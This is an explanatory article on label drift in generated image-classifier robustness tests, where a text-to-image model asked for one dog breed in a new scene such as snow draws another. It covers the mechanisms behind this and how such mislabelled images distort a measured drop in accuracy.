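# Label drift in generated robustness tests: when a new background changes the breed or species

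## Generated test images and the labels they carry

Label drift occurs when a generated test image shows one kind of animal or object but its label names another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, still recognises a golden retriever in snow. She gives a text-to-image model the prompt "a photo of a golden retriever in the snow". The resulting picture has snow, but the dog has a grey and white coat, pricked ears and a narrow muzzle, and looks close to a husky. The classifier outputs "Siberian husky". The picture is still labelled "golden retriever" because that was the breed in the prompt, so the classifier's correct answer counts as an error.

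The example is invented and isn't evidence of how often this happens. The requested class is the class named in the prompt, which the test set then uses as the correct answer. The context is everything else in the image besides the labelled object, including the place, the weather, the surface and nearby things. In the example, the researcher meant to change only the context, but the generator also changed the class.

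### ImageNet and its look-alike classes

Many of these tests take their classes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The version that became standard, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has 1,000 non-overlapping classes, about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, with one correct label per photograph. An ImageNet classifier assigns an image a probability for each of the 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest. Its accuracy is the share of images for which the prediction matches the label.

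In 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test whether algorithms could separate animals that look much alike. The list then had 120 dog breeds, whereas PASCAL VOC, the benchmark before it, had a single "dog" class. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, counted 398 animal classes, of which 269 are wild animals and 127 are domestic breeds (the other two are the trilobite and the triceratops). Weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret are separate classes despite being very similar, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) uses them to show how hard the labelling is. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) groups classes that look similar. Its "husky" group has six classes, including the Eskimo dog, the malamute and the Siberian husky, and its "retriever-like" group has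 ten.

Fine-grained classes, such as dog breeds, differ from their neighbours only in small visual details, so a slightly longer muzzle or a different coat can change the correct label. A school bus with a dent or a new shade of yellow is still a school bus, and the label "dog" is correct for any breed.

An experiment by Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, illustrates how a coarse label can hide breed errors. Li cut objects out of real photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each classifier then chose among eight labels, with every ImageNet dog class counted as "dog". Across 20 classifiers, putting dogs on snow instead of plain grey raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while the same change lowered accuracy on cats by about 20 points. A classifier could have confused every dog breed and still scored perfectly on dogs,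 because the other labels were things like "truck" and "horse". The result therefore doesn't show how well the same classifiers would name the breed.

People find fine-grained classes hard too, which matters when someone has to check generated pictures by eye. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), an entry to the 2012 competition's dog-breed task, illustrates this with several breeds of husky. Russakovsky and colleagues had one annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 more, with five guesses allowed for each. Fine-grained recognition accounted for 37% of the annotator's errors and 7% of those made by GoogLeNet, the winning classifier of 2014. The human figure comes from a single person, and GoogLeNet is long out of date, but people have presumably not become much better at the task since. Annotators needed several minutes of concentration for some breeds of dog, bird and monkey.

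### How a context test works

A context robustness test needs two sets of images for the same classes: baseline images in no particular setting, and images with the new context. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, describe the usual pair of prompts. One reads "a picture of a" followed by the class name, and the other adds "in" and the new setting. The tester runs the same classifier on both sets, scores it against the requested class each time, and subtracts:

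measured drop = accuracy on baseline images − accuracy on images with the new context

A classifier that gets 90 of 100 baseline images right and 70 of 100 snow images right has a measured drop of 20 percentage points. The baseline is meant to correct for faults that affect both sets. If a generator produces poor golden retrievers in both, both accuracies fall and the difference stays roughly fair. If a fault appears only in the snow images, it lowers only their accuracy, and the measured drop includes its effect.

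According to *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023), taking new photographs is slow and expensive, and perhaps infeasible for a polar bear, while searches for uncommon combinations often return pictures that lack either the object or the setting. Cutting and pasting keeps the animal's own pixels, so a retriever stays a retriever, but pasting can itself change a classifier's answers. Li checked for this by pasting objects back into their own photographs. On the 800 resulting images, only 14 of 20 classifiers kept their number of correct answers within 8 of the original count. Text-to-image models can produce realistic pictures of almost any combination, in any quantity, and testers have used them in three ways.

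The simplest way to make a test image is to generate the whole picture from a prompt. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) does this for ImageNet classes, and *Spawrious* (2023) does it for dog breeds on six backgrounds, including snow. The animal is generated along with the background, and only the wording of the prompt constrains its breed.

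Other testers edit real photographs. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a captioning model describes the photograph, a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background, and an image model regenerates the picture to match the new caption while staying close to the original. The edited picture keeps the photograph's label, so *LANCE* discards any caption edit that comes too close to the class word, which prevents "dog" from becoming "cat" in the text. This check applies only to the caption, and the image model still regenerates the animal along with the rest of the picture.

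Another method repaints only the background. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) use a segmentation model to outline the object, then give the photograph and the outline to an inpainting model, which fills in a marked region of an image, in this case everything outside the outline. They chose this method partly because they had seen caption-based editing distort the object. Repainting only the background gives the model the least opportunity to change the breed, provided the outline is accurate; if the outline leaves out an animal's ears, the model will redraw them.

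### The requested class is an instruction

ImageNet's labels began much as a prompt does, with the organisers typing class names into image search engines and collecting the results. People then looked at each candidate photograph beside a definition of the class and voted on whether it belonged. Harder classes needed more votes, so a "Burmese cat" might need five voters to reach a good consensus and a "cat" far fewer. Luccioni and Rolnick later found many wrong labels among the wild animals, but even in those cases somebody had looked at the picture and agreed with the label.

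In a test set generated from prompts, each image is labelled with the class requested in the prompt, and nobody confirms that the image shows that class unless the tester adds a check. Metzen and colleagues rely on the requested class because labelling the finished image would require a way to compute its true class in an unusual setting, and no such tool is generally available. They treat the requested class as true, but list "out-of-class" samples, which are individual generated images that do not show the requested class, among the ways this assumption can fail.

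*Fake it till you make it* (2022) used the names of ImageNet classes as prompts for Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. The prompt "papillon", which is a toy dog breed in ImageNet but means "butterfly" in French, produced butterflies. Adding the broader term "toy spaniel" to the prompt produced the dog instead. Other prompts placed each class in one of 365 scenes, and some of the resulting images lacked the object altogether. The researchers intended the images for training a classifier, where they considered some of this noise harmless or even useful. In a test set, the same images would have incorrect labels. Such errors are easy to notice when a butterfly is labeled as a dog, but anyone except a breeder may miss a malamute labeled as a husky.

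### What can lower the score

The context effect, which the test is meant to find, is the part of the measured drop in accuracy that remains on images that still show the requested class. For example, the classifier labels golden retrievers correctly in the baseline set but gets one wrong when it is shown in snow, even though the dog is still plainly a golden retriever.

Within-class shift is an unrequested change in an object's appearance that leaves the label true. Vendrow and colleagues, who call such unrequested changes "confounding shifts", noticed that plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while the plates that Stable Diffusion draws are almost always empty. An empty plate on a lawn is still correctly labeled, but if the classifier misses it, the tester may attribute the error to the grass when the cause is the missing food. Removing every image of the wrong class doesn't remove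 these shifts, so they remain part of the measured context effect unless the tester also keeps the object's appearance steady between the two sets.

Label drift occurs when the generated object belongs to a different class from the one requested but the label stays the same. The classifier may then identify the object correctly and be marked wrong. It can also be wrongly marked correct, for example if it outputs "golden retriever" for a husky-like dog labeled "golden retriever". The effect on the final score depends on the share of out-of-class images in the test set and on how the classifier classifies them.

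Whether a picture counts as within-class shift or label drift depends on the test's list of classes. Vendrow and colleagues point out that the images a generator produces for "dog" may show quite different breeds from those in the dataset under study. If the test has the single class "dog", a husky in place of a retriever is a within-class shift, perhaps an unhelpful one, but the label is still correct. If the test has 120 breeds and the same picture is labeled as a retriever, the label is false. The same generator can therefore be good enough for the coarse test but unfit for the fine one.

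Dünkel and colleagues consider it essential that generated test images show the class they are meant to represent, and say that removing those that don't has received "surprisingly low attention".

### Wolves, huskies and snow

When a classifier outputs "husky" for a retriever in snow, the error may be the classifier's own, because classifiers, like image generators, can associate animals with places. The best-known demonstration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input led a classifier to its output. The researchers picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on these photographs, using features that an existing image network had extracted. When they ran it on 60 further photographs, it returned "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light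 background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

They next showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. After LIME marked the image regions behind each prediction, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

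The researchers deliberately trained this classifier badly, so the experiment does not show the rate for ordinary classifiers. Real photographs are better evidence for those. The CounterAnimal benchmark sorts photographs from the nature-observation app iNaturalist into animals on their usual backgrounds and animals on unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. According to *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses those photographs, CLIP models (trained to match images with captions) did decently on the usual backgrounds and significantly worse on the unusual ones. No generator made or edited the photographs, so the drop cannot come from a generator changing the species, but the two sets show different individual animals and may differ in more than background.

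Image generators also learn from photographs in which certain animals often appear in certain places. Asked for a golden retriever in snow, a generator may draw a husky because of the word "snow". A classifier may make a similar mistake and label a correctly drawn retriever as a husky because the background is snowy. Both cases appear in the results table as a wrong answer, with golden retriever as the requested class and husky as the output.

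## Why a change of scene can change the animal

Huskies appear in snow more often than most dogs do, and a generator trained on captioned photographs can learn that pattern. The effect can be large even if huskies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 10,000 dog pictures show huskies, and that snow appears in 40% of the husky pictures but only 3% of the others. Then 200 of the 485 snowy pictures, or about 41%, show huskies.

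| | Pictures | Pictures with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies | 500 | 200 |
| Other dogs | 9,500 | 285 |
| All dogs | 10,000 | 485 |

Of the 485 snowy pictures, 200 show huskies, which is 41%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(husky | snow) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.41

A generator that exactly matched the proportions of breeds in these photographs would draw a husky for one in twenty prompts of "a dog" and about two in five prompts of "a dog in the snow".

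Real generators don't keep to such proportions. For *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) made images of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Given only a class name, the newer generators tended to produce images that were less varied than real photographs. Such a generator might draw a husky for nearly every "dog in the snow", or hardly ever. So a tester couldn't predict how many huskies to expect, even with the true figures for the generator's training photographs.

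### Vague prompts and named breeds

A husky is a correct result for the prompt "a dog in the snow", which names no breed, but an error for "a golden retriever in the snow".

Naming the breed in the prompt should keep the animal the same, since captions that contain "golden retriever" mostly belong to pictures of golden retrievers. How well this works depends on how strongly the generator associates the name with the animal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the name alone leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a husky, and that golden retrievers, like the other dogs above, have snow in 3% of their pictures. Adding "in the snow" multiplies the odds of a husky by 40/3, or about 13, so the chance rises to 1.3%. If the breed is one that few people photograph, and whose owners mostly caption their pictures "my dog", its name might leave a 1 in 10 chance of a husky. Adding "in the snow" then raises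 the chance to 60%.

This calculation treats the name and the scene as independent evidence and assumes that the generator combines them according to Bayes' rule, which real generators may not do. Still, it suggests that rarely photographed or rarely named breeds are more prone to label drift, and that the golden retriever is probably among the least prone. One of the real ImageNet photographs captioned by Adamkiewicz and colleagues shows a golden retriever in front of a snowy landscape with flakes falling, so the combination is not very unusual. If a breed's name has only a weak effect on the generator, a tester can try textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the class from example photographs.

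### From words to picture

The open generators in this section are mostly diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to predict that noise, given the noisy picture and its caption. *TaxaAdapter* (2026), which concerns the generation of animal and plant species, gives the standard training objective. It is to minimise the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

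where ε is the noise that the developers added, z_t is the noisy picture in compressed form, t marks how noisy it is, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over 50 steps.

The objective doesn't distinguish between what a word means and what usually appears alongside it. If pictures captioned with "snow" often show dogs with thick grey fur, the network predicts better if it associates "snow" with that fur. The word can then affect the dog's appearance at several stages of generation.

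#### Text encoding

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each token's numbers according to the tokens around it. This helps distinguish a "bat" in a cave from a "bat" in a baseball stadium, but it also lets the scene alter the encoding of the object.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured how often the encoding of one item in a prompt contains information about another. From a prompt such as "tree reflection in the lake", they kept the encoding of "reflection", replaced everything else with blank padding, and generated a picture from the result. They also generated a picture from "reflection" encoded by itself. If a lake appeared in the first picture but not in the second, information about the lake had passed into the encoding of "reflection". For the generator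 FLUX-schnell, they found this in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs of items, or 10.65%. The figure is rough because a vision-language model judged the pictures, and it agreed with human annotators in only 81% of the cases checked for this experiment.

Sometimes the leak changes what the word refers to. When asked for "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the generator drew a zebra crossing. That image would be out of class in a test of zebras in cities. On 110 such prompts, FLUX-dev drew the wrong meaning for 79% and FLUX-schnell for 94%. Kaplan and colleagues had selected the prompts because generated images contradicted the intended meaning, so these figures are not base rates.

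To repair the errors, the researchers encoded the affected item with only its own modifiers, as in "standing zebra", and put that encoding back into the full prompt. Wrong meanings fell to 20% for FLUX-dev and 14% for FLUX-schnell, so most of these errors began in the text encoder, before image generation started. The researchers saw similar errors in Nano-Banana, a closed model from Google.

All 110 prompts use words with more than one meaning. The result applies directly to ImageNet classes with such names, like "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. For a name with only one meaning, such as "golden retriever", the experiment makes it plausible that "snow" could shift the breed's encoding towards that of a similar breed, but the researchers did not test such fine distinctions.

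Word order can matter, depending on the encoder. FLUX mainly uses the T5 encoder, which reads in both directions, so "snow" at the end of a prompt can alter how "retriever" is encoded near the beginning. In the 10.65% of pairs with a leak, information passed forwards and backwards about equally often. Older versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, in which a word can be affected only by the words before it. With that encoder, "snow" can affect "retriever" in "in the snow, a golden retriever" but not in "a golden retriever in the snow".

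Even the first wording doesn't fully separate the animal from the scene. CLIP's encoder adds an end marker and then padding until the prompt is 77 tokens long, and these extra tokens encode information from the whole prompt. Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) showed in *Magnet* that the generator relies on them. When they replaced the end marker and padding for "blue apple" with those from a prompt without the colour word, Stable Diffusion no longer drew the apple in blue, although the rest of the encoding still contained the colour. They also found that the padding mixes up separate objects in a prompt. They tested colours and objects, so applying their findings to scenes and animals is an extrapolation.

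#### Cross-attention

The encoded prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention. At each step, every region of the unfinished picture gives each token a weight and takes in information in proportion to it:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q comes from the regions of the picture, K and V come from the tokens, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The softmax makes the token weights for each region add up to one, so one token's weight can increase only if the weight of at least one other token decreases.

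*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) examines these weights for prompts that generators get wrong. For "a woman writing with a dart", the generator drew a pen. Both "writing" and "dart" had weight in the region around the hand, but "writing" had more. The rest of the prompt led the generator to replace the named object with the one that usually belongs there, and something similar would have to happen to the retriever. For "a howling wolf", "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also a patch of sky, where the generator added a moon that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

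The researchers call the underlying problem contextual contradiction, which occurs when the model associates one thing with something that rules out another. A butterfly can sit in a beehive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, so the prompt "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower.

Most of their examples show an object changing the scene, such as ducks adding water and polar bears adding snow. In label drift, the scene changes the object. The same photographs would teach the model both associations, and the dart example shows that a named object can be overridden, but the attention maps only illustrate the effect and don't measure how often it happens.

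The design of *TaxaAdapter* provides some evidence of a trade-off between species and scene. The method adds a second cross-attention to Stable Diffusion, fed by an encoder that captures the biological classification of species, and a number λ sets the weight of this cross-attention relative to the ordinary prompt. The researchers used λ = 1 to measure species accuracy, but λ = 0.5 for prompts that also specify a setting or a pose, as a compromise between keeping the species right and following the rest of the prompt.

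#### Denoising

A diffusion model forms the large features of a picture first and the details later. Huberman and colleagues show this with the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". The early steps produced a night sky and a moon, and the later steps couldn't change the scene to midday. The researchers then started with a prompt that had "dog" and "bird" in place of the wolf and the bat, and switched to the original prompt partway through. The scene stayed in daylight, while the dog became a wolf and the bird became a bat.

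So the species can still change after the pose and the scene are in place. The small details that separate dog breeds probably also form late, when the picture already contains snow. The network predicts the remaining noise from both the prompt and the unfinished picture, so the snow can influence the dog through the image as well as through the prompt. This is an inference from the wolf and the bat, and no experiment in the paper follows a breed through the steps.

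The early steps can also cause errors. When the researchers used a rat as the placeholder for the bat, the early layout had nothing in the air, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat's wings. If the early steps lay out a sled dog's body, later steps may have to fit a retriever's coat onto it.

#### Guidance

Most generators also exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the generator uses

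prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

With w = 1, the model uses only the prediction made with the prompt. *TaxaAdapter* used w = 3.5, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues chose a low value of 2.0 to preserve some variety.

The difference in brackets includes everything that the prompt changes. If "snow" moves the prediction towards grey fur as well as white ground, guidance amplifies both. It also amplifies the effect of "golden retriever", so raising w to make the snow more obvious could make a husky either more or less likely.

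### When only the scene changes

These mechanisms explain how a scene could change an animal, and an experiment on fruit gives more direct evidence that a scene can change what a generator draws. In *CSF*, Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026) wanted to identify a fine-tuned generator's base model from how it tends to respond to vague prompts. To check that context affects these responses, they changed only the scene in a vague prompt for a fruit, using a dimmed studio, a dish or a wooden floor. They generated 40 images for each scene with the same model and settings, then used CLIP to sort them into apple, nectarine, grapefruit, lime, coconut, honeydew and "others".

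The mix of fruit changed substantially from scene to scene, and it was broader on the dish and the wooden floor than in the studio. None of these images was wrong, because the prompt didn't specify a fruit, just as "a dog in the snow" doesn't specify a breed. The experiment supports the idea that the scene influences which kind the model draws when the prompt leaves that open, but it doesn't show that a prompt for a lime on a wooden floor would produce an apple.

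The size of the shift is also uncertain. With 40 images, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. CLIP classified whole images, including the dish and the floor, so some of the change could come from CLIP labeling similar fruit differently on different surfaces. Having a person sort the fruit with the background removed would avoid this problem.

In the paper's main result, Lee and colleagues used 42 vague prompts to match each of 13 fine-tuned models to the right one of six base families. This worked because the families fill in the missing details differently, and models fine-tuned from them mostly do so in the same way as their base. If the same is true of dogs, a husky rate measured on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be a poor guide to the rate on FLUX, but a better guide to the rate on models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

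A much larger experiment on people suggests that the subject stays mostly the same when the scene changes. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) to produce images of people in 92 professions. Each prompt gave either no scene, a place and activity that suited the profession, or an unrelated place and activity. Across 66,240 images, typical clothing, tools and demographic cues mostly persisted even in the unrelated settings. Scene composition and framing changed most.

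These prompts named the profession, while the fruit prompt did not specify the kind of fruit, which may explain much of the difference. Many professions also have obvious signs such as a uniform, while two breeds may differ by the length of a muzzle. The result is therefore fairly reassuring for a well-known breed with a distinctive look, but much less so for an obscure terrier whose name has a weak effect on the image and whose distinguishing marks are small.

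### How well generators draw breeds and species

A new scene can change the animal more easily if the generator can't draw the species reliably from a plain prompt. *TaxaAdapter* measured this reliability for 500 species, using a classifier trained on real photographs to check whether each generated image showed the requested species. The prompts were either full scientific classifications, from kingdom to species, or common names such as "Brewer's sparrow".

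| Generator | Prompt | Images classified as the requested species |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Scientific classification | 9.32% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Scientific classification | 11.00% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Scientific classification | 12.44% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Common name | 21.28% |
| TaxaAdapter | Scientific classification | 61.98% |

Using a more familiar name for the same species raised FLUX.1-dev's accuracy from 12.44% to 21.28%. Only the wording changed, which fits the argument about rarely named breeds. In a separate test on 1,103 species, captions that described the animal's or plant's appearance raised the model's accuracy from 1.78% to 11.69%.

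These percentages make the generators look somewhat worse than they are, because the classifiers also make mistakes. The classifier used for the 1,103 species correctly identified only about 72% of real validation photographs. Most of the species are also far less familiar than dogs, so the 21% figure is not an estimate for dog breeds, which generators probably draw much better.

Results on ImageNet classes are more encouraging. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs classified generated images comparatively well. However, their 200 classes include only six dog breeds: the chihuahua, Yorkshire terrier, golden retriever, Labrador retriever, German shepherd and standard poodle. The list has no husky or malamute, so the classifier could not output "Siberian husky" at all. It might well label a husky-like picture "golden retriever", which would count as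 correct if the prompt had asked for a golden retriever. Good accuracy on these classes is therefore weak evidence about drift between similar breeds.

Some prompts in that comparison were bare class names and others were detailed captions that also described the background, but the researchers didn't report accuracy separately for each kind of background. *RealRAG* (2025), which gives generators retrieved photographs to work from, also tests fine-grained classes, including the Bluetick, a breed of hound. Its prompts are "A photo of a" followed by the class name, with no scene. Tests like these can show that a generator can draw a breed, but they don't measure whether it still draws that breed when the prompt adds a background such as snow.

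A search found no table of breed or species accuracy by scene for the generators of 2025 and 2026, but it didn't cover closed generators or image editors, so figures for those may exist. For ImageNet classes more broadly, Dünkel and colleagues found that drift grows as the change of scene gets stronger.

*TaxaAdapter* again provides the closest evidence on species, and it is mixed. When the researchers prompted all the models they tested for organisms in natural scenes, the results were similar to those from plain prompts. However, their own model often failed in settings that were rare or absent in its training photographs, such as a Brewer's sparrow on the roof of a car. They don't report a failure rate or say whether the sparrow or the roof came out wrong.

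## PromptAttack and the arithmetic of a mislabelled test set

Metzen and colleagues developed PromptAttack to find settings in which an image classifier fails. It generates pictures of one class in many settings, runs the classifier on them and ranks the settings by how badly the classifier does. Their paper is a good starting point for working out how label drift affects a score, because its definition of classifier error allows for faults in the images.

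### Searching for prompts that fail

The tester begins by listing attributes that might matter and the values each can take. For minivans, Metzen and colleagues listed four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which makes 18,720 combinations. They generated images for only 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appears at least once. For example, "rear view", "orange" and "snowy" must occur together in some prompt, but they need not occur with every size and background.

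Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 16 images for each prompt. The researchers gave the word "minivan" a weight of 1.5, which multiplies its text encoding and seems to make the generator draw the requested object more reliably. PromptAttack ranks the prompts by the median probability that the classifier assigned to "minivan" across each prompt's images, from lowest to highest. It can also rank them by the probability of a particular wrong class, such as "snowplow".

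To check that the search works, the researchers built a car-or-truck classifier from CLIP and planted errors in it, so that it tended to fail on one combination of colour, background and type of car. They did this for 20 of the 100 combinations. With 16 or more images per prompt, PromptAttack ranked the planted combination at or near the top. This is good evidence that the search finds errors when the generator draws the right object. But cars and trucks are easy to tell apart, so the test gives little evidence about how well the search works among dog breeds.

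### Minivans and snowplows

The best-known result comes from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, labelled 25% of these images as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. A third classifier, ViT-B/16, labelled 300 of 1,000 as snowplows. Changing one attribute at a time did not mislead ViT-B/16, so a test that varied only the background would have missed the error. The researchers suggest that snowplows are orange and appear in front of snowy forest more often than minivans do, and that a rear view hides the plough.

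With another prompt, ResNet50 tended to label large green minivans in front of a house as police vans. In a separate experiment on pictures of people, one classifier scored "ape" above "homo" for up to 25% of the images from some prompts, including one for old African men with long hair.

Metzen and colleagues argue that the generator didn't draw snowplows, because ConvNeXt-B classified the same images correctly. If a quarter of the images had shown snowplows, a good classifier would have labelled about a quarter as snowplows. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) use the same argument for object detectors in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. For one set of images of small sports cars on a grey background, one detector labelled every car an airplane and another made no errors.

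The argument is convincing when at least one classifier can reliably separate the two classes, but it is weaker for similar breeds. If one classifier outputs "golden retriever" and another outputs a different retriever breed, the disagreement doesn't show which is right, and the tester may not know either.

The researchers also searched LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images, for real photographs that matched the snowplow prompt, and kept 16 after filtering by hand. ConvNeXt-B labelled six of these as snowplows, and VGG16 and ResNet50 labelled eight each, so the error isn't confined to generated pictures. Oddly, ConvNeXt-B's rate on generated images was only 1%. Perhaps the photographs that CLIP matched most closely to the prompt were unusually hard. Without a matching set of minivans in ordinary settings, nobody can calculate a drop in accuracy from these photographs.

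### Baseline risk

A systematic error, in the paper's definition, is a setting with a high value of

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

where z is the setting, R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss on images in that setting, and R_B(z) is the baseline risk. In the main experiments, the loss on an image is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the requested class. The baseline risk is the loss that would remain even for an ideal classifier, one that knew the true probability of each class for every image. If a blurred dog is equally likely to be a malamute or a husky, even the ideal classifier can't do better than give each a probability of one half. Baseline risk has nothing to do with the baseline images in a context test.

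Subtracting it is meant to separate the classifier's faults from faults in the images. Metzen and colleagues can't calculate it, so they limit themselves to cases where it should be close to zero because the classes don't overlap and each image belongs unambiguously to the requested class. They can then treat R_f(z) alone as the systematic error.

The generator can break this assumption by drawing out-of-class images, and Metzen and colleagues name two other kinds of bad sample:

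- An out-of-subgroup image shows the right class in the wrong setting. Many of the images for "front view of minivan in front of sunny people" had no people in them.
- An out-of-distribution image is unlike any photograph that the classifier should have to handle.

Only an out-of-class image makes the label false, but an out-of-subgroup image can still distort the result. For example, a minivan without snow provides no evidence about the effect of snow, so including it dilutes any measured effect. In a test with cars, CLIP classified about 89% of the images as showing the requested combination of colour, background and type.

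Adding a setting can also remove the object. In an earlier, similar project, *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) prompted for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side. One of the images had the lemon but no visible saltshaker.

### Why breeds and species strain the assumption

Metzen and colleagues kept the baseline risk low partly by leaving out similar classes. They used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, and looked for confusions between minivans and vehicles two steps away, such as snowplows and fire engines. They excluded vehicles one step away because these might look very similar to a minivan, writing that "our focus is not on fine-grained misclassifications". A test of dog breeds or monkey species consists largely of the comparisons they excluded.

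Some classes overlap even in real photographs, so an image can have two correct labels. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, overlap accounts for up to 8.5% of classifiers' errors on ImageNet. It accounts for less than 0.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs from 200 ImageNet classes chosen to avoid overlap. All the overlap errors on ImageNet-A involved living things.

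The other problem is label drift, which Wiles and colleagues measured for plain prompts. They generated ten images for each of the 200 ImageNet-A classes with Google's Imagen. Of the 2,000 images, 79 (3.95%) did not show the requested class. In 29 of these (1.45% of all images), the object came from the wrong WordNet family, as when a prompt for an ocarina produced a maraca. The other 50 errors were within the right family.

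So most of the errors were the closer kind, even though *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, chose its classes so that any confusion between them would be egregious. A list with 120 dog breeds has many more similar classes for an image to drift into. The 3.95% figure is therefore probably too low for breeds, although it comes from a 2022 generator and newer ones may do better.

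These prompts also named no setting, and adding one could raise the error rate. In another experiment, Wiles and colleagues found that a classifier failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats with a plain prompt and on 8.15% of those "walking in the snow". They counted an answer as a failure only if the classifier's top three guesses included neither the Persian cat nor a close WordNet relative, so drawing a tabby instead of a Persian would probably not have affected the result, but drawing a lynx would have. Their check of the generator didn't include snowy prompts, so it can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from Imagen drawing wild cats rather than from the classifier.

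### Splitting the measured drop

The effect of label drift on accuracy is a weighted average. Let

- d be the drift share, the fraction of images that are out-of-class
- a be the classifier's accuracy on the images that still show the requested class
- q be the rate at which it outputs the requested class on the out-of-class images

A fraction 1 − d of the images have a true label, and the classifier gets a fraction a of those right. On the remaining fraction d, the tester marks it correct only when it outputs the requested class, which it does at rate q. The measured accuracy is therefore

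A = (1 − d)a + dq

A classifier that correctly names every dog has a = 1 and q = 0, so its measured accuracy is 1 − d. With a drift share of 15%, it would score 85%.

Now let b be the accuracy on the baseline images, and suppose that none of those are out-of-class. The measured drop is

b − A = b − (1 − d)a − dq = (b − a) + d(a − q)

The first term, b − a, is the context effect. The second is the part that label drift adds.

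Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gets 90% of baseline golden retrievers right. In snow it gets 85% of the real golden retrievers right, but 15% of the images show another breed, and on those it outputs "golden retriever" 10% of the time. A test with 2,000 snow images would come out like this:

| | Images | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retrievers | 1,700 | 1,445 |
| Other breeds | 300 | 30 |
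| All snow images | 2,000 | 1,475 |

The measured accuracy is 1,475/2,000, or 0.7375, a drop of 16.25 percentage points. The context effect accounts for 5 points and label drift for the other 11.25 (0.15 × (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.1125). Treating the whole drop as the effect of snow would overestimate that effect more than threefold.

Drift can also make a context effect look smaller. If both sets have the same drift share and the same q, the measured drop is (1 − d)(b − a). With 15% drift in both, a true effect of 5 points would appear as 4.25. This error is much smaller than the previous one.

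#### Easy and hard classes

The split can mislead when a test pools many classes, because drift may remove more images from some classes than from others. Suppose a test places 100 school buses and 100 terriers in snow, and a classifier gets 98% of buses and 70% of terriers right with or without snow. Its baseline accuracy is 84%. If half of the terrier images drift to another breed, 100 buses and 50 terriers remain, and the classifier gets 133 of those 150 right, or about 89%. The formula then gives a context effect of about −5 points, which wrongly suggests that snow helped.

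The tester can avoid this by calculating b − a separately for each class and then averaging. Here that gives zero, as it should.

#### How large is q?

No general value of q exists for generated images, but real photographs with wrong labels give some idea. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag ImageNet validation photographs with suspicious labels and had five people check each one. For 1,428 photographs, a majority agreed on a different label. The small classifier ResNet-18 output the original, wrong label for 6.5% of these photographs, ResNet-50 for 13.5%, and the much larger NASNet-large for 19.6%.

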